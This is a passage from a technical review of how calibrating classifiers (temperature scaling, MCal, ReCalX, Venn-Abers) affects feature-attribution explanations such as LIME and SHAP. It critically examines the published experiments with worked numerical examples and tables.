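$$\mathrm{Bias}(f)=D_{KL}\big(Q_{\text{masked}}\,\big\|\,Q_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where $Q_{\text{masked}}$ lists the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to each class, and $Q_{\text{clean}}$ lists the shares for the original inputs. If a model predicts "tumour" for half of the clean scans but only 20% of the masked ones, its bias is $0.2\log(0.2/0.5)+0.8\log(0.8/0.5)=0.19$.

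The measure uses only the predicted class of each input, so temperature scaling does not change the bias, whether there is one temperature or one per masking level. Suppose half of the clean scans have a tumour logit of 2 and the other half −2, and masking lowers every logit by 3, to −1 and −5. The model now predicts "healthy" for every masked scan. Dividing −1 by any temperature leaves it negative, whereas adding 3 to the tumour logit restores all the original predictions.

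The measure misses changes in predictions that cancel out. If masking turns 20 "dog" predictions into "cat" and 20 "cat" predictions into "dog", the totals do not change and the bias is zero. The measure also does not account for probabilities, which LIME uses.

### MCal

Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which corrects the logits with an affine map, $R(z)=Wz+b$. The matrix $W$ can rescale and mix the class scores, and the vector $b$ can shift them. The classifier itself stays unchanged. They fit the map on pairs of inputs, a clean one $x$ and a masked copy $x'$, by minimising

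$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(Wf(x')+b\big)_{\hat y(x)}\Big]$$

where $f(x')$ now stands for the logits of the masked copy and $\hat y(x)$ is the class the model predicts for the clean input. MCal therefore needs no true labels. It is trained to recover, from the masked copy, the prediction the model made with everything visible.

With $m$ classes, MCal has $m^2+m$ parameters, which is 20 for four classes but 1,001,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes, and suggest regularisation or a diagonal $W$. They also recommend fitting a separate map for each masking level, which reduced the bias more than a single map did in their experiments.

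They prove that the loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also conclude that training will always reach the same optimal solution, which does not follow. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so different maps can give identical probabilities. And when the map can recover every clean prediction, there is no finite optimum.

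This second case always occurs when nothing is masked. The masked copy is then the clean input, and multiplying its logits by an ever larger number keeps lowering the loss. The map fitted for a masking level of zero therefore pushes the model's confidence towards 1, whether or not the model is usually right. The same thing happened in the hand-fitted temperature example when all ten predictions were right. Sridhar and colleagues stop training after 5,000 steps, which limits how far the confidence can rise.

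### How MCal compares with other repairs

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They used a ViT for brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis), and the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two sets of medical exam questions. For three tabular datasets, including fetal heart monitoring (CTG), they used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They masked image patches with black, replaced words with a dummy string, and replaced table entries with the mean. The figures are missingness bias averaged over masking levels, so lower is better:

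| Dataset | Original | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | Temperature | Platt | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
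| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

"Platt" is vector scaling, which gives each class its own scale and shift. MCal has the lowest bias on every dataset except Brain MRI, where retraining has lower bias.

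The temperature column should equal the original column, which provides a check on the experiment. The two match for the three tabular datasets, and the differences for the images and MedQA are small enough to come from different random masks. On MedMCQA, however, the bias rises from 0.189 to 0.781, which no positive temperature can cause. A negative temperature, which would reverse the order of the classes, or a fault in the evaluation could produce such a jump, but the paper includes no comment on it. This increase should not count as evidence that temperature scaling harms language models.

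In the tabular rows, the original masking and "replacement" columns should also agree, because Sridhar and colleagues describe both as filling in the mean. But they differ by 0.042 on Breast Cancer and 0.036 on CTG. Either the procedures differ in a way the paper does not describe, or the measurements vary by about that much. MCal's improvements are larger than this on all eight datasets, but a difference such as 0.106 against 0.092 may not be meaningful.

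The comparison with retraining somewhat favors MCal, because MCal used a separate map for each masking level, while a single retrained model had to handle every level after training on inputs with each feature hidden half of the time. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single MCal map usually does worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tabular data, retraining sometimes beat MCal, though a single map sometimes beat retraining. MCal's clearest advantage is that it takes seconds to fit and does not alter the model.

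MCal can change the predicted class, so it can also change accuracy. The paper reports that accuracy stayed about the same or improved at every masking level. But the version submitted for review, also titled *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, cautions that the model's wrong predictions on clean inputs can occasionally lower accuracy, because MCal learns from them too.

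### MCal with LIME and SHAP

On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues used two scores to compare LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-value method) with and without a single MCal map. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output for its predicted class when only the $k$ top-ranked features remain visible, so a low value means those features are enough to sustain the prediction. Sensitivity is the drop when the $k$ top-ranked features are hidden. Both scores were lower with MCal for both methods, and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that calibrated models have better explanations.

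The scores do not establish that LIME's ranking improved, because MCal can lower them without changing the ranking. MCal is trained to make masked inputs give the same prediction as clean ones, so it should reduce the drop after masking whichever features LIME selects. A random ranking might also score better with MCal, but the experiment did not test one. The fall in sensitivity fits this explanation. If LIME had become better at finding the features the model needs, hiding them should have hurt the prediction more. The paper instead treats the smaller drop as a sign of a more robust model.

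The units also make the comparison harder. The plotted scores reach 10 and above, so they cannot be differences between probabilities, which never exceed 1. If they are differences between logits, MCal also changes their scale. A fairer test would score the rankings from both versions on the same fixed model.

The individual examples are suggestive at most. In selected brain scans, LIME gave less weight to the border of the image after MCal. For an exam question answered by GPT-4o-mini, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained weight and the anatomical term "suprapubic" lost some. This change is medically plausible because hematuria is a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs in the answer options. However, Sridhar and colleagues say the change needs expert review and further tests of faithfulness.

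### True labels or the model's own prediction

ReCalX and MCal differ in both the form of the correction and the target they are fitted to. ReCalX is fitted to true labels, so its output estimates the chance that the picture shows a dog. MCal's output estimates the chance that the model would predict "dog" if given the whole picture.

A two-class example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the model is right on 80% of clean inputs, and suppose its errors have nothing to do with how well a masked copy reveals the clean prediction. If the masked copy reveals that prediction with probability $r$, the best confidence for MCal's target is $r$, while the best confidence for the true label is $0.8r+0.2(1-r)$:

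| Masking | Clean prediction (MCal's target) | True label (ReCalX's target) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Light | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Heavy | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Complete | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two targets differ most on nearly complete inputs and hardly at all on heavily masked ones. MCal's target is therefore least suitable for a calibrated explanation on those nearly complete inputs, because it treats the model's prediction on the unmasked input as certain.

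On heavily masked inputs, the form of the correction matters more. Decker and colleagues note that when nothing useful is visible, the best prediction is the overall frequency of each class. ReCalX can predict those frequencies only if dividing the logits by a temperature can produce them. Suppose 30% of scans show a tumour and a completely black scan gives "tumour" a logit of 1. Fitting raises the temperature without limit, which lowers the predicted probability of a tumour from 0.73 towards 0.50, still above the correct 0.30. A calibration error of 0.082 remains. An affine map can remove it by shifting the logit to −0.85.

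When classes are equally common, an extremely high temperature does give the right answer. This may be why ReCalX performs so well on ImageNet without changing any predicted class. When black pixels push the model towards an irrelevant class, ReCalX can make all 1,000 probabilities nearly equal, which almost removes the false preference from LIME's regression targets. But if masking makes the model's top class wrong, ReCalX cannot recover the evidence in the pixels that are still visible. MCal might, if the logits still contain that evidence.

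However, a low missingness bias is not always the right goal for a heavily masked input. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and the model classifies every clean scan correctly. On a fully masked scan, the calibrated prediction is 60% "healthy" and 40% "tumour", so the predicted class is always "healthy". The missingness bias is then $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$, higher than any original value in the table, even though the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

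The most promising correction for LIME on heavily masked inputs would be fitted to true labels, separately for each masking level, and would be able to shift class scores as well as rescale them. The Platt baseline is closest in form, but Sridhar and colleagues describe its fit only by reference to Guo and colleagues, who calibrated on clean data. There is no reason to expect a shift learned on clean data to match the one that masking causes. Decker and colleagues report calibration error, while Sridhar and colleagues report shifts in predicted class, so their results cannot settle which method gives LIME better probabilities.

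### Retraining the model or changing the stand-in

Both corrections adjust the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. Other methods try to prevent the problem, either by training the model on masked inputs or by making masked inputs look more natural. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explored both approaches in a study of explanation methods that use inputs unlike the training data.

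In Sridhar and colleagues' comparison, retraining on masked examples worked well for images and tables, but it barely helped on MedMCQA and slightly increased the bias on MedQA. Retraining takes a lot of compute and requires access to the model's parameters. It also produces a new model, whose explanations may not describe the one already in use.

Jain and colleagues proposed changing the architecture instead. A transformer processes an image as a collection of patches, so it can leave patches out rather than painting them black. They found that this avoids missingness bias and makes explanations more reliable. Sridhar and colleagues got weaker results when they modified their own ViT to ignore masked patches. The bias fell from 0.170 to 0.150 on CheXpert and from 0.187 to 0.154 on BreakHis, but rose on the brain scans. Ignoring masked words worked much better for Llama on MedQA, where it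 cut the bias from 0.161 to 0.027. XGBoost has built-in support for missing values, but using it more than doubled the bias on Breast Cancer and CTG.

Changing what replaces the masked patches is the easiest fix to try, but its results are just as uneven. Filling masked patches with the dataset's average colour instead of black reduced the bias on CheXpert from 0.170 to 0.097 but raised it on BreakHis from 0.187 to 0.420. More elaborate methods average the model's output over several plausible replacements, or fill the patches with realistic content from a generative model, which can introduce its own artefacts.

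In Decker and colleagues' measurements, the choice of stand-in sometimes affected calibration more than the clean temperature did. Switching from zeros to blur lowered the unscaled DenseNet121's largest calibration error from 0.377 to 0.071, while scaling the model but keeping the zeros lowered it only to 0.264. The ViT and SigLIP also improved more from the switch than from scaling, but ResNet50's error hardly changed. Blurring probably helps partly because it hides less. If a blurred dog still looks like a dog, the model stays accurate and its confidence is better justified, but LIME then measures the effect of losing detail instead of losing the segment.

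## Experiments comparing explanations before and after calibration

Several groups have compared explanations of a model before and after calibrating it. Nearly all of their published results favour calibration, but it is less clear what improved. Researchers usually want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that the features it ranks highest are the ones the model relies on most. Nobody knows the true ranking for a real network, so each experiment uses a substitute measure, such as how quickly the model's score falls as the top-ranked pixels are blurred. Calibration changes the probabilities that many of these measures use, so the measured result can improve even though the features stay in the same order.

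### Scoring the explanation's own probability

In *Calibrated Explanations*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) argue that faithfulness to the model is not enough, because if the model is poorly calibrated, "high fidelity is more likely to convey harm than benefit". In a separate experiment, the same group trained random forests and XGBoost models on 25 two-class datasets, calibrated them with Platt scaling or Venn-Abers, and ran LIME on the models with and without calibration. After calibration, the ECE and log loss of the explanations moved closer to those of the models. The group concluded that better calibrated models have better calibrated explanations.

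ECE and log loss both compare a probability with a true label. A feature weight has no true label, so the natural choice is to score the probability that the explanation implies for the original input, which in LIME is the intercept plus all the weights. This tests the linear model's probability but not how LIME divides it among the features. In the head-and-background example, the implied probability is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9. Swapping the two weights would leave that probability, and therefore ECE and log loss, unchanged, even though the explanation would then wrongly rank the background above the head.

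LIME's and the model's probabilities may also have moved closer together simply because calibration made the model's outputs less extreme. In the three-segment example with equal weights, LIME's linear model gives the full image a "probability" of 1.20 at $T=1$, while the classifier gives 1.00. At $T=2.5$ the figures are 1.02 and 0.96. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06 because a straight line fits moderate probabilities better than saturated ones. It would shrink by the same amount even if 2.5 were the wrong temperature for calibration.

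Venn-Abers also works differently from temperature scaling. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function from the model's score to a probability that never decreases as the score rises. Löfström and colleagues describe how it fits this function twice for each new example, once with the example labelled negative and once with it labelled positive. The two fits give probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, and the final estimate is

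$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

Venn-Abers calibration gives a probability of 0.64 when $p_0=0.60$ and $p_1=0.70$. If hiding a feature lowers the model's score but leaves it on the same step of the calibration function, the calibrated probability hardly changes and the feature seems to have almost no effect. Temperature scaling keeps such differences, so results for Venn-Abers do not automatically apply to it. Platt scaling is closer to temperature scaling, since for a two-class model it amounts to a temperature plus a shift.

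### Weights defined by calibrated probabilities

*Calibrated Explanations* is also the name of the group's explanation method, which uses Venn-Abers from the start. It changes one feature at a time and defines the feature's weight as the calibrated probability for the original input minus the average calibrated probability for the altered versions. In an example from a diabetes dataset, a patient's probability of diabetes is about 0.6 and a glucose level above 106.5 has a weight of 0.11, so the average probability with a lower glucose level would be about 0.49. These weights are therefore easier to interpret than LIME's, which come from a regression over many masked inputs.

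Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 two-class datasets, with 20 test cases from each. When they explained the same model 30 times, the weights were practically identical, because the method draws no random masks. They then resampled the training and calibration data and trained a new model 30 times. The weight of the most influential feature had an average variance of 0.015 for XGBoost and 0.012 for random forests. The probabilities of the uncalibrated models had a variance of 0.016.

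The experiments did not include the same method without calibration, so they cannot show whether calibration made the weights more robust. On the diabetes data, the variances of 0.017 and 0.015 correspond to standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.12, which are larger than the glucose weight of 0.11 in the example. Training the model again on a different sample could therefore plausibly change a weight of that size by as much as its own value.

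### When calibration does not improve the model

Calibrating a model before explaining it can only help if it improves the model's calibration, and whether it does so varies for the tree-based models in the LIME experiment. In *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023), Venn-Abers and isotonic regression lowered a random forest's ECE from 0.15 to 0.03, while Platt scaling helped less. Across 150 combinations of dataset and test fold in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), Venn-Abers reduced XGBoost's log loss by 12.6% on average and improved it in 84.7% of cases. But calibration tended to harm models that were already well calibrated, such as CatBoost, which is also tree-based. Temperature scaling had the mildest effect of the five calibration methods compared.

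*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a user study of explanations in which researchers wanted to show participants a random forest's confidence in its loan predictions. To calibrate that confidence, they tried isotonic regression, Platt scaling and two versions of Venn-Abers. Most of these methods slightly worsened accuracy, log loss, ECE and the other measures, though isotonic regression was a partial exception. The researchers kept the uncalibrated forest. Each calibrated version was an ensemble of ten forests from cross-validation, so part of the difference may come from comparing different models. The study did not test whether calibration changed the explanations.

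### Calibration and deletion tests

Scafarto and colleagues directly tested how temperature scaling affects explanations, but left out LIME and SHAP, which they considered computationally demanding and not entirely suited to images. They used five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), food or birds, and explained 2,500 images from each dataset before and after calibration. Two of the explanation methods, Sensitivity and Integrated Gradients, use the model's gradients. The other two, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, need only its outputs, and calibration changed their explanations the most.

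RISE is close enough to LIME for its results to be relevant. It hides random parts of the image, as LIME does, and gives pixel $i$ the score

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N\,q}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_{ji}\,f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the class probability under mask $j$, $m_{ji}$ is 1 if that mask keeps the pixel, and $q$ is the chance of keeping it. With many masks, $S_i$ is the average probability over masks that keep the pixel. The average over all masks is $\bar f=qS_i+(1-q)H_i$, where $H_i$ is the average over masks that hide it. Rearranging gives

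$$S_i-H_i=\frac{S_i-\bar f}{1-q}$$

The left side is the pixel's LIME weight when all masks count equally. Since $\bar f$ and $q$ are the same for every pixel, RISE and equal-weight LIME rank the parts of an image in the same order if they use the same kind of mask. Scafarto and colleagues used 4,000 smooth-edged masks on an 8 × 8 grid, with $q=0.6$. LIME uses irregular segments instead, so their RISE results are only an approximate guide to LIME.

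Meaningful Perturbation searches for a single mask instead of averaging over random ones. It looks for a small, smooth region whose removal greatly lowers the class probability, by minimising

$$\lambda\|1-m\|_1+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m)+f(x\odot m)$$

The first term penalises hiding a large area. The second penalises ragged masks, using the total variation (the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels). The third is the class probability for the masked image $x\odot m$.

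Scafarto and colleagues judged the explanations with a deletion test. They ranked the pixels by importance, replaced them with blurred ones in that order, and recorded the probability of the originally predicted class at each step. The deletion area is the area under this curve. A smaller area means the probability fell faster, which suggests that the pixels ranked highest were important to the prediction. Overconfident models start with higher probabilities, so Scafarto and colleagues divided each curve by its starting value.

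Calibration lowered the deletion area most for Meaningful Perturbation, followed by RISE, and had little effect on the two gradient methods. In early experiments, Scafarto and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which use a network's internal structure. Calibration hardly affected these three methods, and the paper omits the results. The published comparisons therefore make calibration look more widely useful than the full set would.

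### A lower deletion area for the same ranking

Dividing by the starting value does not remove the effect of temperature. Suppose a two-class model's logit is 6 for the original image and falls to 4, 2 and 0 as blurring spreads. The mean normalised probability over these four points is a simple version of the deletion area:

| T | Mean normalised probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.870 |
| 1 | 0.842 |
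| 2.5 | 0.801 |
| 5 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.888 |

The pixels disappear in the same order in every row, so the ranking is equally good at every temperature. But raising $T$ from 1 to 2.5 lowers the score from 0.842 to 0.801, which would count as an improvement in faithfulness.

Scafarto and colleagues checked for such a bias with random explanations. They divided each image into 100 segments, deleted the segments in five random orders, and averaged the resulting curves. They found similar curves before and after calibration and concluded that the normalisation introduces no bias.

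That check covers only the logits that random deletion produces. If the logits were 6, 4, 1 and −1, the mean would be 0.747 at $T=1$ and 0.750 at $T=2.5$, so the bias would be almost zero. An explanation that ranks the important pixels first might produce logits of 6, 0, −1 and −2, and the mean would rise from 0.473 to 0.580. The bias can work in either direction, and it may even have counted against calibration for Meaningful Perturbation, the method whose scores fell fastest.

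A cleaner test would score the explanations from both versions of the model using the same set of outputs. Temperature scaling leaves the logits unchanged, so the experimenters could run each deletion sequence once and compare how quickly the logit falls. Any remaining difference would come from the order in which the pixels are deleted.

Scafarto and colleagues also counted the images for which an explanation had a smaller deletion area than random deletion. This share rose after calibration in all but one of the combinations of model and method. The comparison gives better evidence than the raw areas because temperature affects the random curve too, but it can still mislead when the two curves cross. For example, if an explanation produces logits of 6, 5 and −2 and random deletion produces 6, 1 and 0, the explanation has the smaller mean at $T=1$ (0.705 against 0.745) but the larger mean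 at $T=2.5$ (0.766 against 0.733).

### Whether calibration caused the gains

If calibration is responsible for the gains, explanations should be best at the temperature that calibrates the model. Scafarto and colleagues tested this by running Meaningful Perturbation on two CIFAR-100 classifiers at a range of fixed temperatures. The deletion area was smallest at the calibrated temperature and grew at higher and lower temperatures. The two-class example has a similar U-shaped curve, with its minimum at 2.5, even though the explanation stays the same, so the shape is weak evidence that calibration helps. The position of the minimum is more persuasive, because the measure's bias gives no obvious reason for it to match the calibrated temperature in both networks.

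This explanation fits the results for Dirichlet calibration, the other correction in the experiment, less well. Dirichlet calibration multiplies the log-probabilities by a matrix and adds a shift, so it can change the predicted class. It improved the deletion results more than temperature scaling did, although the two methods usually left similar calibration errors. For a VGG16 network on food photographs, the calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.03 with temperature scaling but only to 0.063 with Dirichlet calibration. Scafarto and colleagues think Dirichlet calibration had the larger effect because it can change the predicted class. If so, part of the gain came from explaining different predictions.

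For Meaningful Perturbation, calibration also changes the balance between the probability and the two penalties. A two-class model with a logit of 6 has a probability of 0.998, and the slope of that probability with respect to the logit is 0.0025. At $T=2.5$ the slope is 0.031, about twelve times as large. The classifier therefore has much more influence on the search for a mask, while $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Lowering both penalties for the uncalibrated model might have a similar effect. Scafarto and colleagues did not tune the optimisation settings, and they recommend calibration partly to avoid artefacts when tuning is not feasible. Tuning the penalties for both versions of the model would show how much of the gain depends on calibration.

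### Smoothness and stability

Scafarto and colleagues also measured how smooth the explanations were. They converted each one into a black-and-white map of important and unimportant pixels and computed its total variation, which is lower for smoother maps. Total variation fell after calibration for both RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, by about a factor of ten for the latter. Smooth maps are easier to read, but smoothness is not evidence of faithfulness, because a single round patch in the middle of every image would also have low total variation, whatever the model relied on.

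The stability test compared the explanations of 150 CIFAR-100 images with those of 40 slightly noisy copies of each image. Calibration made Meaningful Perturbation considerably more stable and had little effect on most of the other methods. RISE remained the least stable of the four after calibration. Using more masks could make it more stable but would require more computation.

Decker and colleagues ran a similar test on LIME. They made tiny changes to 200 ImageNet images and measured how much the explanations changed, which they call sensitivity. They compared the original model with ReCalX. The table gives LIME's average sensitivity alongside the model's KL calibration error averaged over masking levels:

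| Stand-in | Model | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, ReCalX | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, ReCalX | Fall in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | ResNet50 | 0.224 | 0.009 | 1.349 | 1.190 | 12% |
| Zeros | DenseNet121 | 0.163 | 0.006 | 1.174 | 0.952 | 19% |
| Zeros | ViT | 0.094 | 0.005 | 1.498 | 1.155 | 23% |
| Zeros | SigLIP | 0.072 | 0.013 | 1.215 | 0.963 | 21% |
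| Blur | ResNet50 | 0.247 | 0.013 | 1.321 | 1.202 | 9% |
| Blur | DenseNet121 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 1.224 | 1.118 | 9% |
| Blur | ViT | 0.014 | 0.004 | 1.399 | 1.224 | 13% |
| Blur | SigLIP | 0.026 | 0.006 | 1.518 | 1.349 | 11% |

Sensitivity fell in every row, but larger reductions in calibration error did not consistently come with larger reductions in sensitivity. With zeros, ReCalX reduced calibration error the most for ResNet50 and the least for SigLIP, yet sensitivity fell much more for SigLIP than for ResNet50. With blur, the ViT was the best calibrated model before ReCalX, and its sensitivity fell the most. Four models are too few to rule out a relationship, but the pattern suggests that something other than calibration error contributed.

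Smaller LIME weights could account for a drop in measured sensitivity. If sensitivity is the distance between two explanations, halving all the weights halves it. A temperature of 1,000 would then make almost any explanation look stable, because all its weights would be close to zero. Dividing the distance by the size of the original explanation prevents this. In the main text, Decker and colleagues define sensitivity only as the amount by which explanations change, and do not specify such a division.

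Decker and colleagues seem to have divided the distance between explanations by size. With equal weights on the masks, the squares of an image's LIME weights add up to at most 1, so two explanations can be at most 2 apart, but they report a maximum sensitivity of 2.339 for LIME on the ViT before calibration. This is not certain, because a plain distance could also exceed 2 if they gave every pixel its segment's weight and summed over pixels, or if LIME used very uneven proximity weights.

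If the measure is relative, the LIME explanations are unstable even after ReCalX. Two unrelated explanations of equal size are typically about 1.41 apart. The ViT's value of 1.498 with zeros would mean a tiny change to an image typically produced an unrelated explanation. The value of 1.155 after ReCalX would correspond to a cosine similarity of only about 0.33, where 1 means the explanations are proportional.

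Much of this instability may come from LIME's random masks, unless the experimenters reused the same masks for the original and the altered image. Feature ablation, which hides one feature at a time and needs no random masks, had a lower average sensitivity for every model. However, some of the feature ablation values may be copying errors. For the uncalibrated ResNet50 and SigLIP, the average and maximum sensitivities are identical to three decimals with zeros and with blur, which is very unlikely for two different ways of masking an image. The LIME results contain no such duplicates.

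Dividing changes in LIME's weights by the size of those weights would not remove the effect of saturation. When a model is nearly certain, hiding one segment may change its probability by only 0.002, and a slight change in the image can easily double such a small weight. A higher temperature makes these weights larger and their relative changes smaller, whether or not it calibrates the model. Greater stability is useful to anyone who has to act on an explanation, but it does not show that LIME found the right features.

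### Retraining without the most important features

The retraining test avoids the problem of scale because it uses only the ranking of the features. The experimenters remove the highest-ranked features, train a new model without them, and measure how much the loss rises. A larger rise means the explanation identified features that the new model needed. Because the new model is trained without those features, the test does not depend on how the old model responds to masked inputs.

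Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on tabular data by removing the top-ranked features and retraining the model. They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 examples, averaged them into one importance score per feature, and trained each reduced model with three random seeds. On Electricity, a two-class dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 24% with the original ranking and by 33% with the ReCalX ranking.

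Wherever the two rankings differed, the loss was consistently higher with ReCalX, for both a multilayer perceptron and a tabular ResNet. Decker and colleagues report similar results for six other datasets and for importance scores based on LIME. These results are their best evidence that calibration can improve a ranking, because a method cannot do well on this test just by shrinking its weights or making its probabilities less extreme.

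But the test measures which features are useful for predicting the label, and the existing model may rely on others. Suppose a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the model uses only the Celsius column. A faithful explanation ranks Celsius first. Removing that column doesn't reduce accuracy after retraining, because the new model can use Fahrenheit instead, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. ReCalX fits its scaling temperatures to true labels, so its good results on a test of how well features predict the label are not surprising.

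The test also covers only global importance, and an average over 1,000 examples can improve while many individual explanations get worse. Averaged Shapley values differ slightly from the quantity in the theorem on predictive power, so the results agree with the theorem's general prediction but do not test it directly.

### Human attention and object locations

In their earlier workshop paper, Decker and colleagues compared individual explanations with human judgements. The first test used 200 ImageNet images annotated with the regions that people consider important for recognising the object. It measured human alignment, which is the Spearman rank correlation between these annotations and the explanation's scores. The second test, also on 200 images, measured the localisation score, which is the share of the explanation's total positive weight that falls inside a box drawn around the labelled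 object. Both tests used zeros for masking.

| Measure | Model | LIME, original | LIME, ReCalX | Shapley, original | Shapley, ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alignment | DenseNet | 0.193 | 0.210 | 0.164 | 0.240 |
| Human alignment | ViT | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| Human alignment | SigLIP | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| Localisation | DenseNet | 0.333 | 0.342 | 0.362 | 0.382 |
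| Localisation | ViT | 0.313 | 0.316 | 0.335 | 0.349 |
| Localisation | SigLIP | 0.413 | 0.417 | 0.455 | 0.479 |

All twelve scores improved, but LIME's improved much less than those for Shapley values. For DenseNet, human alignment rose by 9% with LIME and 46% with Shapley values. Shapley values depend more than LIME does on almost fully masked images, where these models were worst calibrated, which could explain the difference.

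Some of the LIME gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the results have no error bars. If the change in alignment varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over 200 images would have a standard error of 0.007, which is as large as SigLIP's gain. All twelve results are gains, but they are not independent because they come from only three models and two explanation methods.

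Dividing all the weights by the same number affects neither measure, so shrinkage cannot explain the gains. Adding a constant to every weight does not affect human alignment either, because the ranking stays the same, but it can change localisation. If the object has a weight of 0.30 and the background 0.10, the object's share is 75%. Subtracting 0.05 from both raises it to 83%, while adding 0.05 lowers it to 70%. ReCalX can cause such shifts because its temperature depends on how much of the image is hidden. The localisation scores also lack a reference point. An explanation that gave every pixel the same positive weight would score the fraction of the image that the box covers, but the paper does not report that fraction.

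Neither measure tests faithfulness directly. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation highlights the water and scores badly on both measures, while one that highlights the boat scores well but hides the model's mistake. Decker and colleagues treat the measures as proxies for whether an explanation highlights informative features, arguing that a calibrated explanation should favour features that carry information about the true class. Their later paper adds four images on which ReCalX concentrates the Shapley values on the object, but they chose these examples because the explanations had changed substantially.

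### The missing comparison with ordinary temperature scaling

The explanation results in the main tables and figures of both ReCalX papers compare the uncalibrated model with ReCalX. Decker and colleagues included ordinary temperature scaling only when they measured calibration error, so the explanation results cannot show how much of the benefit requires a separate temperature for each masking level.

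The calibration errors suggest that the benefit of ordinary temperature scaling depends on the model. For ResNet50 masked with zeros, the clean temperature lowered the average error from 0.224 to 0.060, about three quarters of the reduction that ReCalX achieved, so ordinary scaling might provide much of the benefit for that model. For the ViT, the clean temperature raised the average error from 0.094 to 0.117, so its explanations should get worse if calibration error matters.

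Electricity would make a good test case because the clean temperature raised the multilayer perceptron's maximum error from 0.153 to 0.166, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.016. If better calibration under masking caused the better feature ranking, the clean temperature should do no better than the original model in the retraining test. If the clean temperature did nearly as well as ReCalX, the improvement would have some other cause, such as less saturation. Adding a deliberately wrong temperature above 1 would help separate the two effects. All the explanations could use the same stored logits.

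Scafarto and colleagues tested ordinary temperature scaling, but not LIME. The LIME experiment on 25 datasets used Platt scaling and Venn-Abers. None of these studies therefore measures how the faithfulness of LIME's weights changes when a user fits one temperature to clean data, which is the simplest and most common way to calibrate before explaining a model.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results by late 2026. The closest follow-up is the MCal study, in which Sridhar and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on brain scans with and without their own correction. They tested ordinary temperature scaling only on missingness bias, which no temperature can change, and left tests of calibrated classifiers with more explanation methods and measures to future work. Published null results are also scarce. The clearest ones for explanations concern three methods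 that Scafarto and colleagues left out because calibration barely affected them.

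## The costs of calibrating first, and the choice of what to explain

Calibrating a classifier changes the quantity that LIME explains. In the head-and-background example, the head's weight was 0.6 for the model's scores and 0.3 for the observed frequencies. Both weights are correct, but the first describes the deployed model and the second describes the true chance of a class. Researchers disagree about which one an explanation should describe.

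### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines a closely related dispute about how to fill in hidden features when computing Shapley values. Interventional Shapley values ignore correlations between hidden and visible features, so they test the model on combinations that may never occur. Observational Shapley values fill in only what is plausible given the visible features. The paper argues that neither choice is right in general, because interventional values are true to the model and observational values are true to the data.

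Their example for explaining the model is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know what the bank's model responds to, even if the model is wrong about who defaults.

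To show when an explanation should follow the data, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so an explanation faithful to it misses genes that affect the response. This is a problem for a biologist who wants to find those genes and has no particular interest in the model.

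Chen and colleagues also found that the biologist could change the model instead of the explanation. With an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, the interventional values recovered more of the 40 than with the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. Calibrating before LIME also adjusts the model and then applies an ordinary explanation method.

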